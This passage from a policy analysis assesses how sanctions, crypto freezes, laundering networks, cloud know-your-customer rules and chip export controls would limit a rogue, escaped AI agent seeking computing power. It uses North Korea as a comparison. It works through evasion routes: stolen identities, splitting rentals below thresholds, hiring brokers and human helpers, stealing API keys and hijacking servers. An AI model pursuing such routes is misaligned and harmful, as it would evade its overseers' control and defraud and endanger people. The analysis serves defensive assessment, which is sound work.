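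Huione, a Cambodian financial group, lasted longer. In July 2024 Tether froze a Huione wallet that had received about $35 million from the theft of the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. Cambodia's central bank then declined to renew Huione Pay's licence, but the company kept operating. FinCEN cut the group off from the American financial system in October 2025, and in December, 17 months after the freeze, the central bank announced Huione Pay's liquidation. In May 2025 the messaging app Telegram removed a sister business, Huione Guarantee, a marketplace where launderers advertised. Elliptic found that merchants moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee, whose daily takings were soon close to Huione Guarantee's.

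The money entering the mixer Tornado Cash fell 68% in the 30 days after the Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, according to Chainalysis. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee, Lee and Martin, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found an immediate and lasting fall in transactions and in the variety of users. But North Korean hackers, the users the Treasury most wanted to stop, were still using the mixer in 2024 and 2025, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team.

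The loss of other customers still hurts a thief, because a mixer with fewer legitimate users offers less cover.

Freezing individual wallets has had modest results against Iran. Elliptic reports that in June 2025 Tether froze about $37 million in wallets linked to Iran's central bank, or 7% of the USDT that Elliptic knows the bank bought. The bank had already moved most of the rest.

### Laundering for a fee

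Many criminals now hire others to launder their money. FinCEN (2025) defines professional money laundering as laundering by third parties for a fee or commission, and regards Chinese money laundering networks as among the most significant threats to the American financial system. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that officials used to call these groups organisations, but now call them networks because they are decentralised and flat. Arresting one broker therefore leaves the others in place.

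Sanctions may have helped these networks grow. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* argues that after Western governments sanctioned the mixers Tornado Cash and Sinbad in 2022 and 2023, North Korea's laundering became much more complex and the country handed most of it to Chinese intermediaries. TRM sells tracing services, but its account matches what investigators told Owen and També. The change also makes tracing harder, because North Korean money mixes with scam proceeds once a Chinese group takes over.

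Chainalysis estimates that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion in laundering it detected. Its estimate of total laundering in 2020 was $10 billion. Part of the increase since then must come from better detection, since Chainalysis keeps adding addresses to its database.

Official data support the scale of these figures better than their growth. In August 2025, FinCEN analysed suspicious activity reports from 2020 to 2024 that appeared to involve Chinese networks, and found about $312 billion in transactions, or $62 billion a year. Banks filed 85% of the reports. Most of these transactions moved ordinary money through American accounts, whereas Chainalysis counts payments on blockchains, so the totals overlap very little. Griffin and Mei, the academics who studied scams, traced $75.3 billion into suspicious exchange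 accounts between January 2020 and February 2024, or about $18 billion a year. Because they used their own methods and looked at only one type of crime, their estimate makes $16.1 billion for the Chinese networks seem plausible.

Chainalysis reports that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, up 162% from the previous year, mainly because of sanctions evasion, but this figure needs more caution. If it includes all $93.3 billion of A7A5 transfers, everything else came to about $61 billion, barely more than the roughly $59 billion implied for 2024. The increase would then mostly reflect one Russian token, whose users move it many times a year, and would be weak evidence about crime in general.

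### Higher prices and slower purchases

Sanctions have been better at making purchases expensive than at preventing them. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, found that the prices Russia paid for Chinese goods subject to Western export controls rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. By 2024, Russia was paying about 72% more than it would have if its prices had risen at the same rate as other buyers'. Paying also became harder after the United States threatened in December 2023 to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry, as many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments.

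North Korea shows the same effects on a smaller scale. Western payment platforms closed some of its IT workers' accounts, which delayed or blocked their wages, so the workers moved towards cryptocurrency. 38 North describes how the country's hackers changed the way they cashed out. In 2017 they were turning from large exchanges to individual traders, by 2022 they favoured exchanges in Eastern Europe and Asia that mostly ignored police requests, and by 2025 they relied on underground brokers. Each change left them with fewer partners, who took a share of the money.

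Sanctions did not stop Russia's war, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that cybercrime still pays for North Korean weapons. The war and the weapons program might have been larger without sanctions, but nobody can observe how many missiles North Korea would have built with another 15% of the Bybit money.

Both governments can also tolerate high prices because they can tax their people or steal more, but a freelancing agent that barely covers its costs can't. If computing power cost such an agent 72% more, its server would cost about $25,100 a month instead of $14,600, and it would need 40 accepted projects instead of 23. The same increase would hardly affect an agent that had just stolen $50 million.

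North Korea has also tried to avoid brokers by paying and charging directly in USDT. In 2024 it arranged to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT, and one of its companies tried to buy Russian fuel with USDT. An agent that paid its host in cryptocurrency would also avoid brokers, and its costs would then depend less on the laundering market than on how many hosts check where the coins came from.

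### Whether a broker would serve software

The people who run these networks know some of their customers personally. FinCEN says Huione Pay officials knew that one customer was linked to North Korea and that at least one official met him regularly. An AI agent can't meet anyone in person, but it may not need to, because much of this business happens on messaging apps. A cryptocurrency firm told Owen and També that its North Korea-linked customers now write complicated, grammatical English, possibly with the help of software. A broker might not realise a customer was an AI, and there is no evidence on whether brokers would care.

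A broker could cheat an AI agent more easily than he could cheat North Korea. A broker who steals North Korea's coins loses a client worth many millions of dollars and makes an enemy of a government with agents abroad. He would have little to fear from stealing $50,000 from an unknown customer, so he might charge an AI agent more or take its money. Marketplaces like Huione Guarantee reduce this risk by holding the payment until both sides have delivered. Closing such a marketplace might hurt an AI agent with no reputation more than it hurts North Korea, which has brokers who already know it.

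Lower-level helpers may be easier to scare off. Investigators told Owen and També that money mules usually want nothing more to do with an account once they learn that a North Korean is behind it. Some mules might react the same way if they learned they were working for an escaped AI, especially if doing so were clearly a crime. Others might find it less alarming than working for North Korea. Either way, an investigator would first have to find the mule and know who the customer was.

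Rewards could also persuade brokers to inform on their customers. A broker who charges 10% earns $5,000 from a customer with $50,000 to launder, so a $50,000 reward would be ten times his fee. The same broker would earn $10 million from a customer with $100 million, and few governments would offer a larger reward. Rewards would therefore work best while an agent was still laundering small sums. The broker would also have to notice something odd about his customer and believe that the police would not arrest him for coming forward.

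## Checking who rents or buys computing power

When an AI agent pays its host in cryptocurrency, the host may be the only firm able to ask who the customer is, and few laws require it to. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed bank-style checks for cloud companies. At the time, American providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. Export rules have since added duties concerning some very large customers, but not customers who rent a single server.

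### What a cloud company knows

Cloud companies already collect a lot of information about their customers to send bills, stop fraud and keep the machines running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024) studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed some of the providers to find out what information they hold and how much of it a customer could disguise.

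| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet address, device | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Measurements across machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements inside a machine | How hard the chips and their memory are working | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
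| What the customer is running | Code, data, settings | No | Providers generally can't look |

The data that identifies a customer is the easiest to fake. A provider can have reliable records showing that an account rented eight H100s for a month, but can't be certain that the person named on the account ordered them. Heim and colleagues think providers could verify identities well if they concentrated on the few customers who use the most computing power. They suggest copying the enhanced checks that banks run on risky customers, which can include commissioning a report on the people behind a company. Such reports would be far too expensive to commission for every customer with one server.

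A provider controls the machines, so it could close a rogue agent's account within minutes, but it would have to learn from someone else which account to close. Heim and colleagues say providers cannot currently block a particular model, even one that spreads like a computer worm, without looking at customers' code or data.

Usage measurements might hint at what a customer is running. Researchers trained software on records from a research computing centre, and it correctly identified which of ten AI model designs was in use about 95% of the time. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so real customers' work would vary more, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. A rogue agent would be even harder to detect, because a model uses chips in much the same way whether it is answering a chatbot's customers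 or planning a theft.

### Resellers and sellers who take cryptocurrency

Large providers know their largest customers fairly well. Egan and Heim note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. But a customer who wants one server can often sign up online with a card, and the provider mainly cares whether the card works.

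When a reseller rents machines from a larger company and rents them out again, the larger company's records name the reseller, and only the reseller has any record of who is using the machines. A small firm may have no one whose job is to check who its customers are. In a marketplace where many owners offer their own machines, there may be no company that keeps customer records.

Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, describe networks on which anyone, including software, can buy computing power without opening an account. Their project is a speculative design for AI agents that carry out dead people's wishes, but they say the computing services already exist, naming Venice.ai, which sells answers from AI models for cryptocurrency, and Phala, which offers computing inside sealed hardware. They conclude that an agent can already buy its own inference.

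A customer who buys inference can use only the models the seller chooses to run. Venice.ai, for example, offers open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agent built on one of those models could keep running through such a service, but an agent that had escaped with a laboratory's unreleased model would need a machine, such as a rented server, where it could install that model. Sealed hardware would suit it well because the host couldn't see what was running, although the host could still switch the machine off.

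Nobody knows how many sellers would rent a server to an anonymous customer paying in cryptocurrency. An assessor could estimate this by trying to rent the same eight-GPU server from a sample of providers, resellers and marketplaces and recording what information each one asked for.

### A scheme built for training runs

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply to customers whose total computing passes a threshold, which the government would set and revise. They suggested starting at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. Providers bill by the hour for each type of chip, so they can convert a customer's bill into a number of operations without looking at what the customer is doing. A provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

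Those checks would cover the company's registration papers, tax number and directors, and the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner. The provider would verify them against government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and look into any sub-letting. Afterwards it would watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. Warning signs to report to the government would include a customer being on a sanctions list, internet addresses in a country of concern, and funding from an unclear source. The provider would also keep records of the customers it had served or refused, and share information with other providers to catch customers who split their orders among them.

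The question about funding would probably be the hardest for a rogue agent to answer. An applicant can easily invent a business purpose, but a company that pays with recently stolen coins has to explain where they came from, and the ledger may show that the explanation is false.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a rogue AI model that behaves like a worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they want providers to make sure that customers are legitimate legal entities. But they designed the threshold for developers who train frontier models (the most capable ones), and left the question of computing power used to run models to later work.

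Arithmetic shows how far below the threshold an agent could stay. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10^25 operations as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny of training runs. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI work, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so in a year an eight-GPU server does at most:

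$$8 \times 10^{15} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}$$

At that rate, the eight-H100 server would need 40 years to reach 10^25 operations. An agent that rented 10,000 H100s from one provider would get there in under two weeks. If it rented them as 1,250 servers under different names, each account would take 40 years.

Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall well below or well above the threshold. They are probably right about training, because a developer needs thousands of linked chips at once. But copies of an agent can work separately, so their numbers could grow one server at a time.

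### The American proposal of 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would reach much smaller customers. In 2021 President Trump ordered the department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers, as a defence against hackers. According to Mayer Brown (2024), the department asked for comments that September, but no rule followed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered it to cover foreign resellers as well and authorised it to require reports when foreigners trained large AI models that could help hackers.

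The proposal came out on 29 January 2024 and had three parts, which the law firm Blank Rome lists:

- providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a written customer identification programme like a bank's
- the department could ban or restrict access for certain foreign people or places
- providers and resellers would have to report foreign customers they knew to be training such models

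Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the proposal's definition of covered services, which includes free trials. A rogue agent's first server would therefore be covered, however small the bill. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, notes that the definition would also include proxy services and content delivery networks, and calls the requirements potentially burdensome. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal would make American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance. That would help with the reseller's missing records.

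The main weakness of customer verification as a limit on rogue agents is that the duty covers only foreign customers. Providers would have to collect enough information from every applicant to determine who was foreign, but an agent with a stolen American identity or an American helper would pass as domestic.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign of a final version as of late 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI training reports but left Trump's own 2021 order in place. Egan and Heim had also expected the federal register of company owners to expose shell companies, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies from it.

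### Export rules that reach into the data centre

Export controls have moved faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company could still rent such chips in a third country. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service, not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

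On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies using remote access to get around the restrictions on shipments. It took effect four days later, though BIS is still taking comments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, counted across all the data centres an operator links together. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers.

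Under the rule's know-your-customer duty, suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether any of their customers come from the listed countries. A refusal or inability to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that a supplier who gets no answer is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to find out about their customers' customers, because the rule also covers computing power sold through intermediaries.

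A rogue agent has no headquarters, and one using an American nominee's company would pass the nationality test regardless of size. The rule could still hinder such an agent indirectly, because data centres that need American chips now have a commercial reason to learn who is behind their large resellers, and a reseller that can't identify its customers becomes a risk to them. This incentive applies only to large amounts of computing power, and it may not last. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. That support gives companies an argument for challenging the rule in court.

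BIS had already attached similar conditions to particular sales. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It requires the recipient to have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration was imposing such requirements deal by deal while declining to enforce the worldwide licensing system it had inherited. The November rule formally abolished most of that system.

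Elsewhere, the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, but its duties fall on the model's developer, not the company that rents out the chips. The EU's money-laundering rules cover banks and cryptocurrency firms, not cloud companies as such, and Britain's are similar. China's Cybersecurity Law goes further. It requires companies that provide network access and certain other online services to obtain users' real identities, and Chinese cloud companies generally ask for them. North Korea's use of bank accounts in Chinese citizens' names suggests that a borrowed name defeats this kind of rule too.

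### A threshold low enough for one server

A threshold of $10,000 a month would fall below the $14,600 monthly rent for an eight-GPU server. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers who rent AI chips for at least $100 a month, and the number of customers falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in spending. If checking a company and its owners costs $500, mostly for an analyst's time, then checking the 1,000 customers at or above the threshold would cost $500,000. The figures in this example are invented, but cloud spending is probably about this lopsided.

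| Check everyone who spends more than | Customers checked | Total cost | Cost as a share of the smallest checked customer's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a month | 10 | $5,000 | 0.004% |
| $100,000 a month | 100 | $50,000 | 0.04% |
| $10,000 a month | 1,000 | $500,000 | 0.4% |
| $1,000 a month | 10,000 | $5 million | 4% |
| $100 a month | 100,000 | $50 million | 42% |

If the threshold were $10,000 a month in spending, the company would check one customer in a hundred, and each check would cost less than two days' bill for even the smallest of them. Below $1,000, the full check becomes unreasonable for students and hobbyists. Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system, with a light check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for the largest. An automated light check at $2 per customer would cost this company another $200,000.

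The agent could avoid a monthly threshold by renting a server for two weeks, paying $6,720, and then moving to another company. A threshold based on hardware would be harder to avoid. If the full check applied to anyone who asked for eight linked GPUs, even briefly, the agent would face a new check at each company. Heim and colleagues rate the hardware a customer orders as among the hardest facts to disguise. The agent couldn't easily rent four GPUs from each of two companies, because the chips running one large model have to exchange data much faster than the internet allows. It would have to switch to a model small enough to run on fewer chips, which would probably make it less capable.

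A larger agent could pass the check repeatedly under different names. This resembles structuring, in which people break up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit at American banks. Suppose an agent uses 80 stolen identities to rent 1,250 servers from 50 companies. Each company would have 25 of the agent's accounts, all in different names, and none would look unusual. If the companies pooled their lists, they would find 80 people who were each renting large servers from about 16 companies and spending about $230,000 a month across them. An honest business might use two or three providers to guard against breakdowns, but rarely 16.

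Egan and Heim recommend that providers compare customer lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common and learn nothing about the rest. They also warn that American competition law may restrict sharing between rivals, and they ask the government for guidance. Comparing names would fail if the agent had a separate identity for every server, so the companies would have to match payment cards, wallets or contact details. The agent could also still use foreign sellers outside the arrangement, and Egan and Heim concede that customers who value privacy might move to them.

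### Computing power on someone else's bill

All of these checks assume that the agent becomes a customer. In March 2026 someone stole about $600,000 of AI computing from METR without becoming a customer, according to METR's own account (2026).

A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a rented cloud computer and managing them through a web page. The page was supposed to require a login, but a flaw in its AI-written code silently switched the login off and left the page open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, probably by looking through newly registered websites, and asked one of the agents to reveal its API key, a string of characters that lets software use a paid service at the key owner's expense. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to query publicly available models, at an average cost of about $29,000 a day.

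Identity checks could not have caught this because the account holder, METR, was a genuine customer, and payment checks could not have caught it because the AI developer had given METR the credits for free. Victims usually notice a theft when the bill arrives, but METR had no bill. Its staff were also used to large and erratic usage, and its internal dashboard didn't show all staff the requests that the developer was rejecting for exceeding limits. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

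Alerts work best for customers with steady spending. Suppose a firm normally spends $500 a day on AI services and asks for a warning at $1,000. A thief using $29,000 worth of services a day would set it off in about 25 minutes. A thief who took $400 a day would never set it off, and would get $12,000 worth of computing a month, most of the price of an eight-GPU server. For a customer like METR, whose legitimate usage varies widely, a warning at twice the normal level would go off constantly. A hard limit on each key helps more, because it caps the loss even if nobody reads the warning.

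Stolen keys are becoming a business. The consultancy KPMG describes how criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI services, so that it recorded every key that passed through it. In May 2026 attackers got into a cloud account at the AI company Braintrust that held its customers' keys. Secure Blink's *Braintrust Confirms AWS Cloud Breach, Issues Emergency API Key Rotation Alert* (2026) points out that anyone using those keys would have looked like a legitimate user. Braintrust had confirmed only one affected customer at the time. The same month, attackers again probed METR's systems, making heavy use of AI agents to search for weaknesses. They may have wanted access to the most capable models. A rogue agent could carry out similar attacks for itself.

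An API key only gives access to a model that somebody else runs. A stolen cloud login can be more useful to an escaped agent, because it may let the agent start new servers and install anything on them. Most figures on such hijackings come from cloud companies rather than governments. Google reported in 2021 that intruders had used 86% of a sample of 50 compromised cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that hijackers usually want computing power more than the victim's data.

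A fraudster can also open an account and never pay. According to the Justice Department, Charles Parks of Nebraska used several names and companies in 2021 to open accounts with two cloud providers. He persuaded them to give him more computing power and more time to pay, then left more than $3.5 million in unpaid bills. He used the computing power to mine cryptocurrency worth just under $1 million, and in August 2025 a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Parks got less than 30 cents from each dollar of computing, but an agent that wanted the computing itself would get its full value. Cloud companies can limit this kind of fraud cheaply by giving new customers little credit. With a $1,000 limit, an agent would get 50 hours on an eight-GPU server from each false identity.

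### Buying the chips

An agent could buy hardware instead of renting it from a host. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, eight H100s would cost $240,000, or 16 months' rent. American law restricts the export of these chips much more than their sale inside the country, so a domestic buyer mainly faces the seller's commercial checks.

The record of smuggling shows how well sellers detect false buyers when the law does require them to look. BIS tells exporters to be suspicious of customers who are reluctant to say how they will use a product, and its guidance on AI chips adds buyers with no history of receiving such chips. Smugglers have repeatedly got past these checks with ordinary-looking companies:

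| Case | What prosecutors described | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that the company exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025 | The company and its owner pleaded guilty; agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 Nvidia A100 chips that reached China through a property company that had never dealt in property | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025; agents stopped two later shipments |

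The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. At $30,000 a chip, the Texas case would involve about 5,300 chips, less than 4% of that figure. Governments have responded by widening the controls. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned recipients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department withdrew its draft of a broader plan to require approval for chip exports worldwide in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

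The smugglers had warehouses, vehicles and staff, all of which an AI agent would have to hire. Someone has to sign for each delivery, install and connect the server, and replace parts that fail. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of eight American homes, and needs strong cooling. A helper might manage one in a workshop. But 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers and need more than 12 megawatts before cooling, which means a purpose-built site, a contract with an electricity company and usually planning permission. Each of these leaves documents with a human's name on them, and the operators couldn't move the site when investigators got close.

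Consumer graphics cards avoid some of this, since shops sell them to anyone and they run on household power. An agent could pay people to keep a few cards at home, much as North Korea's workers pay Americans to host laptops. The cards would suit only smaller models. The agent would also need a helper for every few cards, and any helper might talk to the police or sell the hardware.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register of advanced chips, with identity checks on buyers, a record of each change of owner, and checks on where the chips are after sale. They designed it to stop dangerous training runs, and it wouldn't prevent an agent from renting computing power. But if police found a rogue copy of an agent running on chips in a rented workshop, they could use the register to find out who had bought the chips and what else that buyer had ordered.

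## Judging all the controls together

Freezes, laundering fees and rising rents each take something from a rogue agent, and an assessor needs to know how much computing power it could still afford. For an agent that steals, suppose that S is its takings in a year, s is the share that companies and governments freeze, f is the share that launderers keep, and p is the hourly rent of one H100. The number of chips it could run all year is:

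$$N = \frac{S\,(1-s)(1-f)}{8{,}760 \times p}$$

The illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour now looks low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. Another measure was at $2.95 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At $2.95, an eight-GPU server costs about $17,200 a month, or $207,000 a year, and 10,000 H100-equivalents cost $258 million a year.

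### What a thief could afford

The cautious inputs below assume a modest theft and controls that work about as well as they ever have. The amount stolen is the $4.6 million that Anthropic's agents took in simulated attacks, the share frozen comes from the Binance theft, and the laundering fee is the largest usual discount on tainted stablecoins. The pessimistic inputs assume a theft of $300 million, in line with METR's example of agents that win 5% of the business email fraud market. They also assume that authorities freeze as small a share as they did after the Bybit theft, and that launderers charge the 2% that a Chinese broker charged a Mexican cartel.

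| | Cautious | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Takings in a year | $4.6 million | $300 million |
| Share frozen | 44% | 3.5% |
| Share that launderers keep | 20% | 2% |
| Usable money | $2.1 million | $284 million |
| Eight-GPU servers it could rent all year | 10 | 1,372 |
| Share of the bill for 10,000 H100-equivalents | 0.8% | 110% |

Even the cautious thief could pay for ten servers, so an agent that can steal millions could keep a single copy running despite freezing and fees at today's levels. The thief would have to steal only about $460,000 a year to keep one server running. Renting 10,000 chips would be much harder, because the thief would have to steal $577 million a year with the cautious controls, or $273 million with the pessimistic ones.

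Takings affect the result far more than any other input. The next table shows how the result changes when each cautious input is switched, one at a time, to its pessimistic value.

| Input changed | Servers it could rent all year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Launderers' share | 12 |
| Share frozen | 17 |
| Takings | 650 |

Even if no funds were frozen and laundering were free, the cautious thief could afford only 22 servers. The amount stolen affects the estimate so much partly because its range is so wide, and the range is wide because nobody has measured how much an agent could steal. The estimate is therefore mostly a guess about the agent's criminal skill.

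Freezing would matter more if it were nearly complete. If issuers and exchanges stopped 99% of a $300 million theft and launderers kept 20% of the rest, the thief could afford only about 12 servers. Issuers are unlikely to reach that share, since they can't freeze bitcoin or ether.

A thief with $284 million might also fail to find 10,000 chips. Marino and Juels call obtaining cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from being able to acquire resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. That is fair for renting one server, but for larger orders, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster (a large group of linked chips) to trying to buy drugs. SemiAnalysis sells data on rental prices and helps AI laboratories find capacity, so it knows the market but also benefits from being seen as an expert on it. If laboratories with lawyers and credit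 struggle to find capacity, an unknown buyer should struggle more.

### Stolen computing and honest work

An agent that steals computing power doesn't need S, so freezing and laundering fees don't affect it. The thief who used METR's key took $600,000 of computing in three weeks, enough to rent an eight-GPU server for almost three years. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that language models hacked computers and copied themselves without human help.

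An agent that breaks into servers is limited by how quickly their owners notice. The number of servers it holds is the number it breaks into each day multiplied by the number of days it keeps each one. To hold 1,250 eight-GPU servers whose owners take 30 days to notice, it would have to break into about 42 a day. If the owners noticed within three days, it would need about 417 a day. Spending alerts and firewalls therefore limit this agent much as banks limit one that pays for its servers.

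When an agent earns its income honestly, nobody reports the payments as theft, so s is close to zero, and the agent may never need a launderer. But it earns little, so rent matters a great deal. At $2.95 an hour, an agent paid the Remote Labor Index's average price would need about 27 accepted projects a month to keep one server, compared with 23 at $2.50. The extra rent costs it as much as a 15% laundering fee would. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since January 2026, and rents for the newer H200 had risen 160%. If rents keep rising faster than agents improve, they will do more to keep freelancing agents out of business than any rule has so far.

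The agent would need about 34,000 accepted projects a month to rent 10,000 chips with honest earnings. So an honest agent would probably stay small, and the checks that matter to it are those of the marketplace that pays it and the cloud company that hosts it.

### A sanctioned state and a rogue agent

North Korea is the best-documented adversary these controls have faced. An assessor who wants to use its record to predict how a rogue agent would fare should first weigh each difference between the two.

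| | Sanctioned state | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Has land where foreign police can't go | Runs on machines that their owner can switch off |
| Staff | Thousands of trained workers, and brokers who know them | Copies of itself, and humans it has to hire |
| Patience | Can leave stolen coins alone for years | Owes rent every month |
| Arrest | Protects its own people at home | Can't go to prison, but its helpers can |
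| Growth | Needs years to train a hacker | Can start a copy as soon as it has a machine |
| Conversion | Needs ordinary money for most purchases | May pay a host directly in cryptocurrency |

The agent's speed is a smaller advantage than it looks, because human thieves can automate laundering too, as the Binance thieves did. The FBI published 628 of their addresses two days after the theft and asked companies to block them, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Within another week, the thieves had used more than 20,000 wallets. Such a list goes out of date quickly whether a person or an AI agent is moving the money.

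The state's patience is a larger advantage. North Korea loses little by leaving most of the unfrozen Binance money in wallets for weeks. A freelancing agent with two months of savings would lose its server if a bank or issuer held its money for three months. It could move to a cheaper machine in the meantime, but would probably earn less. Temporary holds could therefore stop a small agent, and they are usually easier to justify than confiscation because the owner gets the money back if the suspicion is wrong.

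The agent's clear advantage is that it can copy itself. North Korea can't duplicate its best hacker, and if police in another country arrest one of its workers, it has to train another. If a host shuts down one copy of the agent while others are running, the agent loses only that copy's machine and money.

Human helpers are the agent's main weakness. Qu and colleagues worry that agents will recruit people for crimes through services like RentaHuman, a platform where AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks. But a hiring platform is a company with records of who paid for each job, so it is easier to police than a broker in a chat group. North Korea's helpers have kept working even though courts have sent some of them to prison, so deterrence would make help more expensive without ending it.

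A state could also shelter an agent, which would remove most of the differences. The state would supply territory, electricity and patience, and the agent would supply copies of itself. Foreign governments could at least threaten the state with consequences.

A rogue agent would be worse than North Korea at holding and converting a very large sum, but better at spreading small sums over many accounts. A control that failed to stop North Korea from cashing out could still work against an agent, particularly if it relies on delay. Monitoring designed for large flows would probably be less effective against an agent than against North Korea.

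### When one failure opens several gates

Suppose an agent has to get past four identity checks, at a freelance marketplace, a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange and a cloud company. Assessors test each check separately and find that it passes one false applicant in ten. It is tempting to multiply:

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

That would mean that only one false applicant in 10,000 gets through all four. But the multiplication is valid only if passing one check says nothing about the next. Now suppose that 5% of false applicants use an identity that works everywhere, perhaps because it belongs to a real person who is helping them. For each check still to pass 10% of applicants overall, the other 95% must each have about a 5.3% chance. The chance of passing all four is then:

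$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.053^4 \approx 0.05$$

This is one in 20, which is 500 times higher than the multiplication suggests, although every separate test would give the same 10%.

Checks fail together when they depend on the same thing. Four firms might consult the same credit bureau or buy the same liveness software. A country with lax rules could supply a company registration, a bank account and a hosting contract, each making the next look more legitimate. The American government seems to have this problem in mind in its chip controls. Under its November 2026 rule, it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power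 use.

The Bybit theft may be an example of one weak control. *바이낸스, 北 해킹 1조대 암호화폐 세탁 연루*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The ICIJ found records of about $900 million in ether flowing into five accounts at Binance. The ether was apparently part of the stolen coins and would be 60% of the theft. The link is partly inferred from a sharp rise in the accounts' trading during the ten days when the laundering probably took place, and it is unclear who owns the accounts now. Binance replied that nobody can technically block deposits to an exchange. That is true of the blockchain, but an exchange can still stop a customer from trading or withdrawing them.

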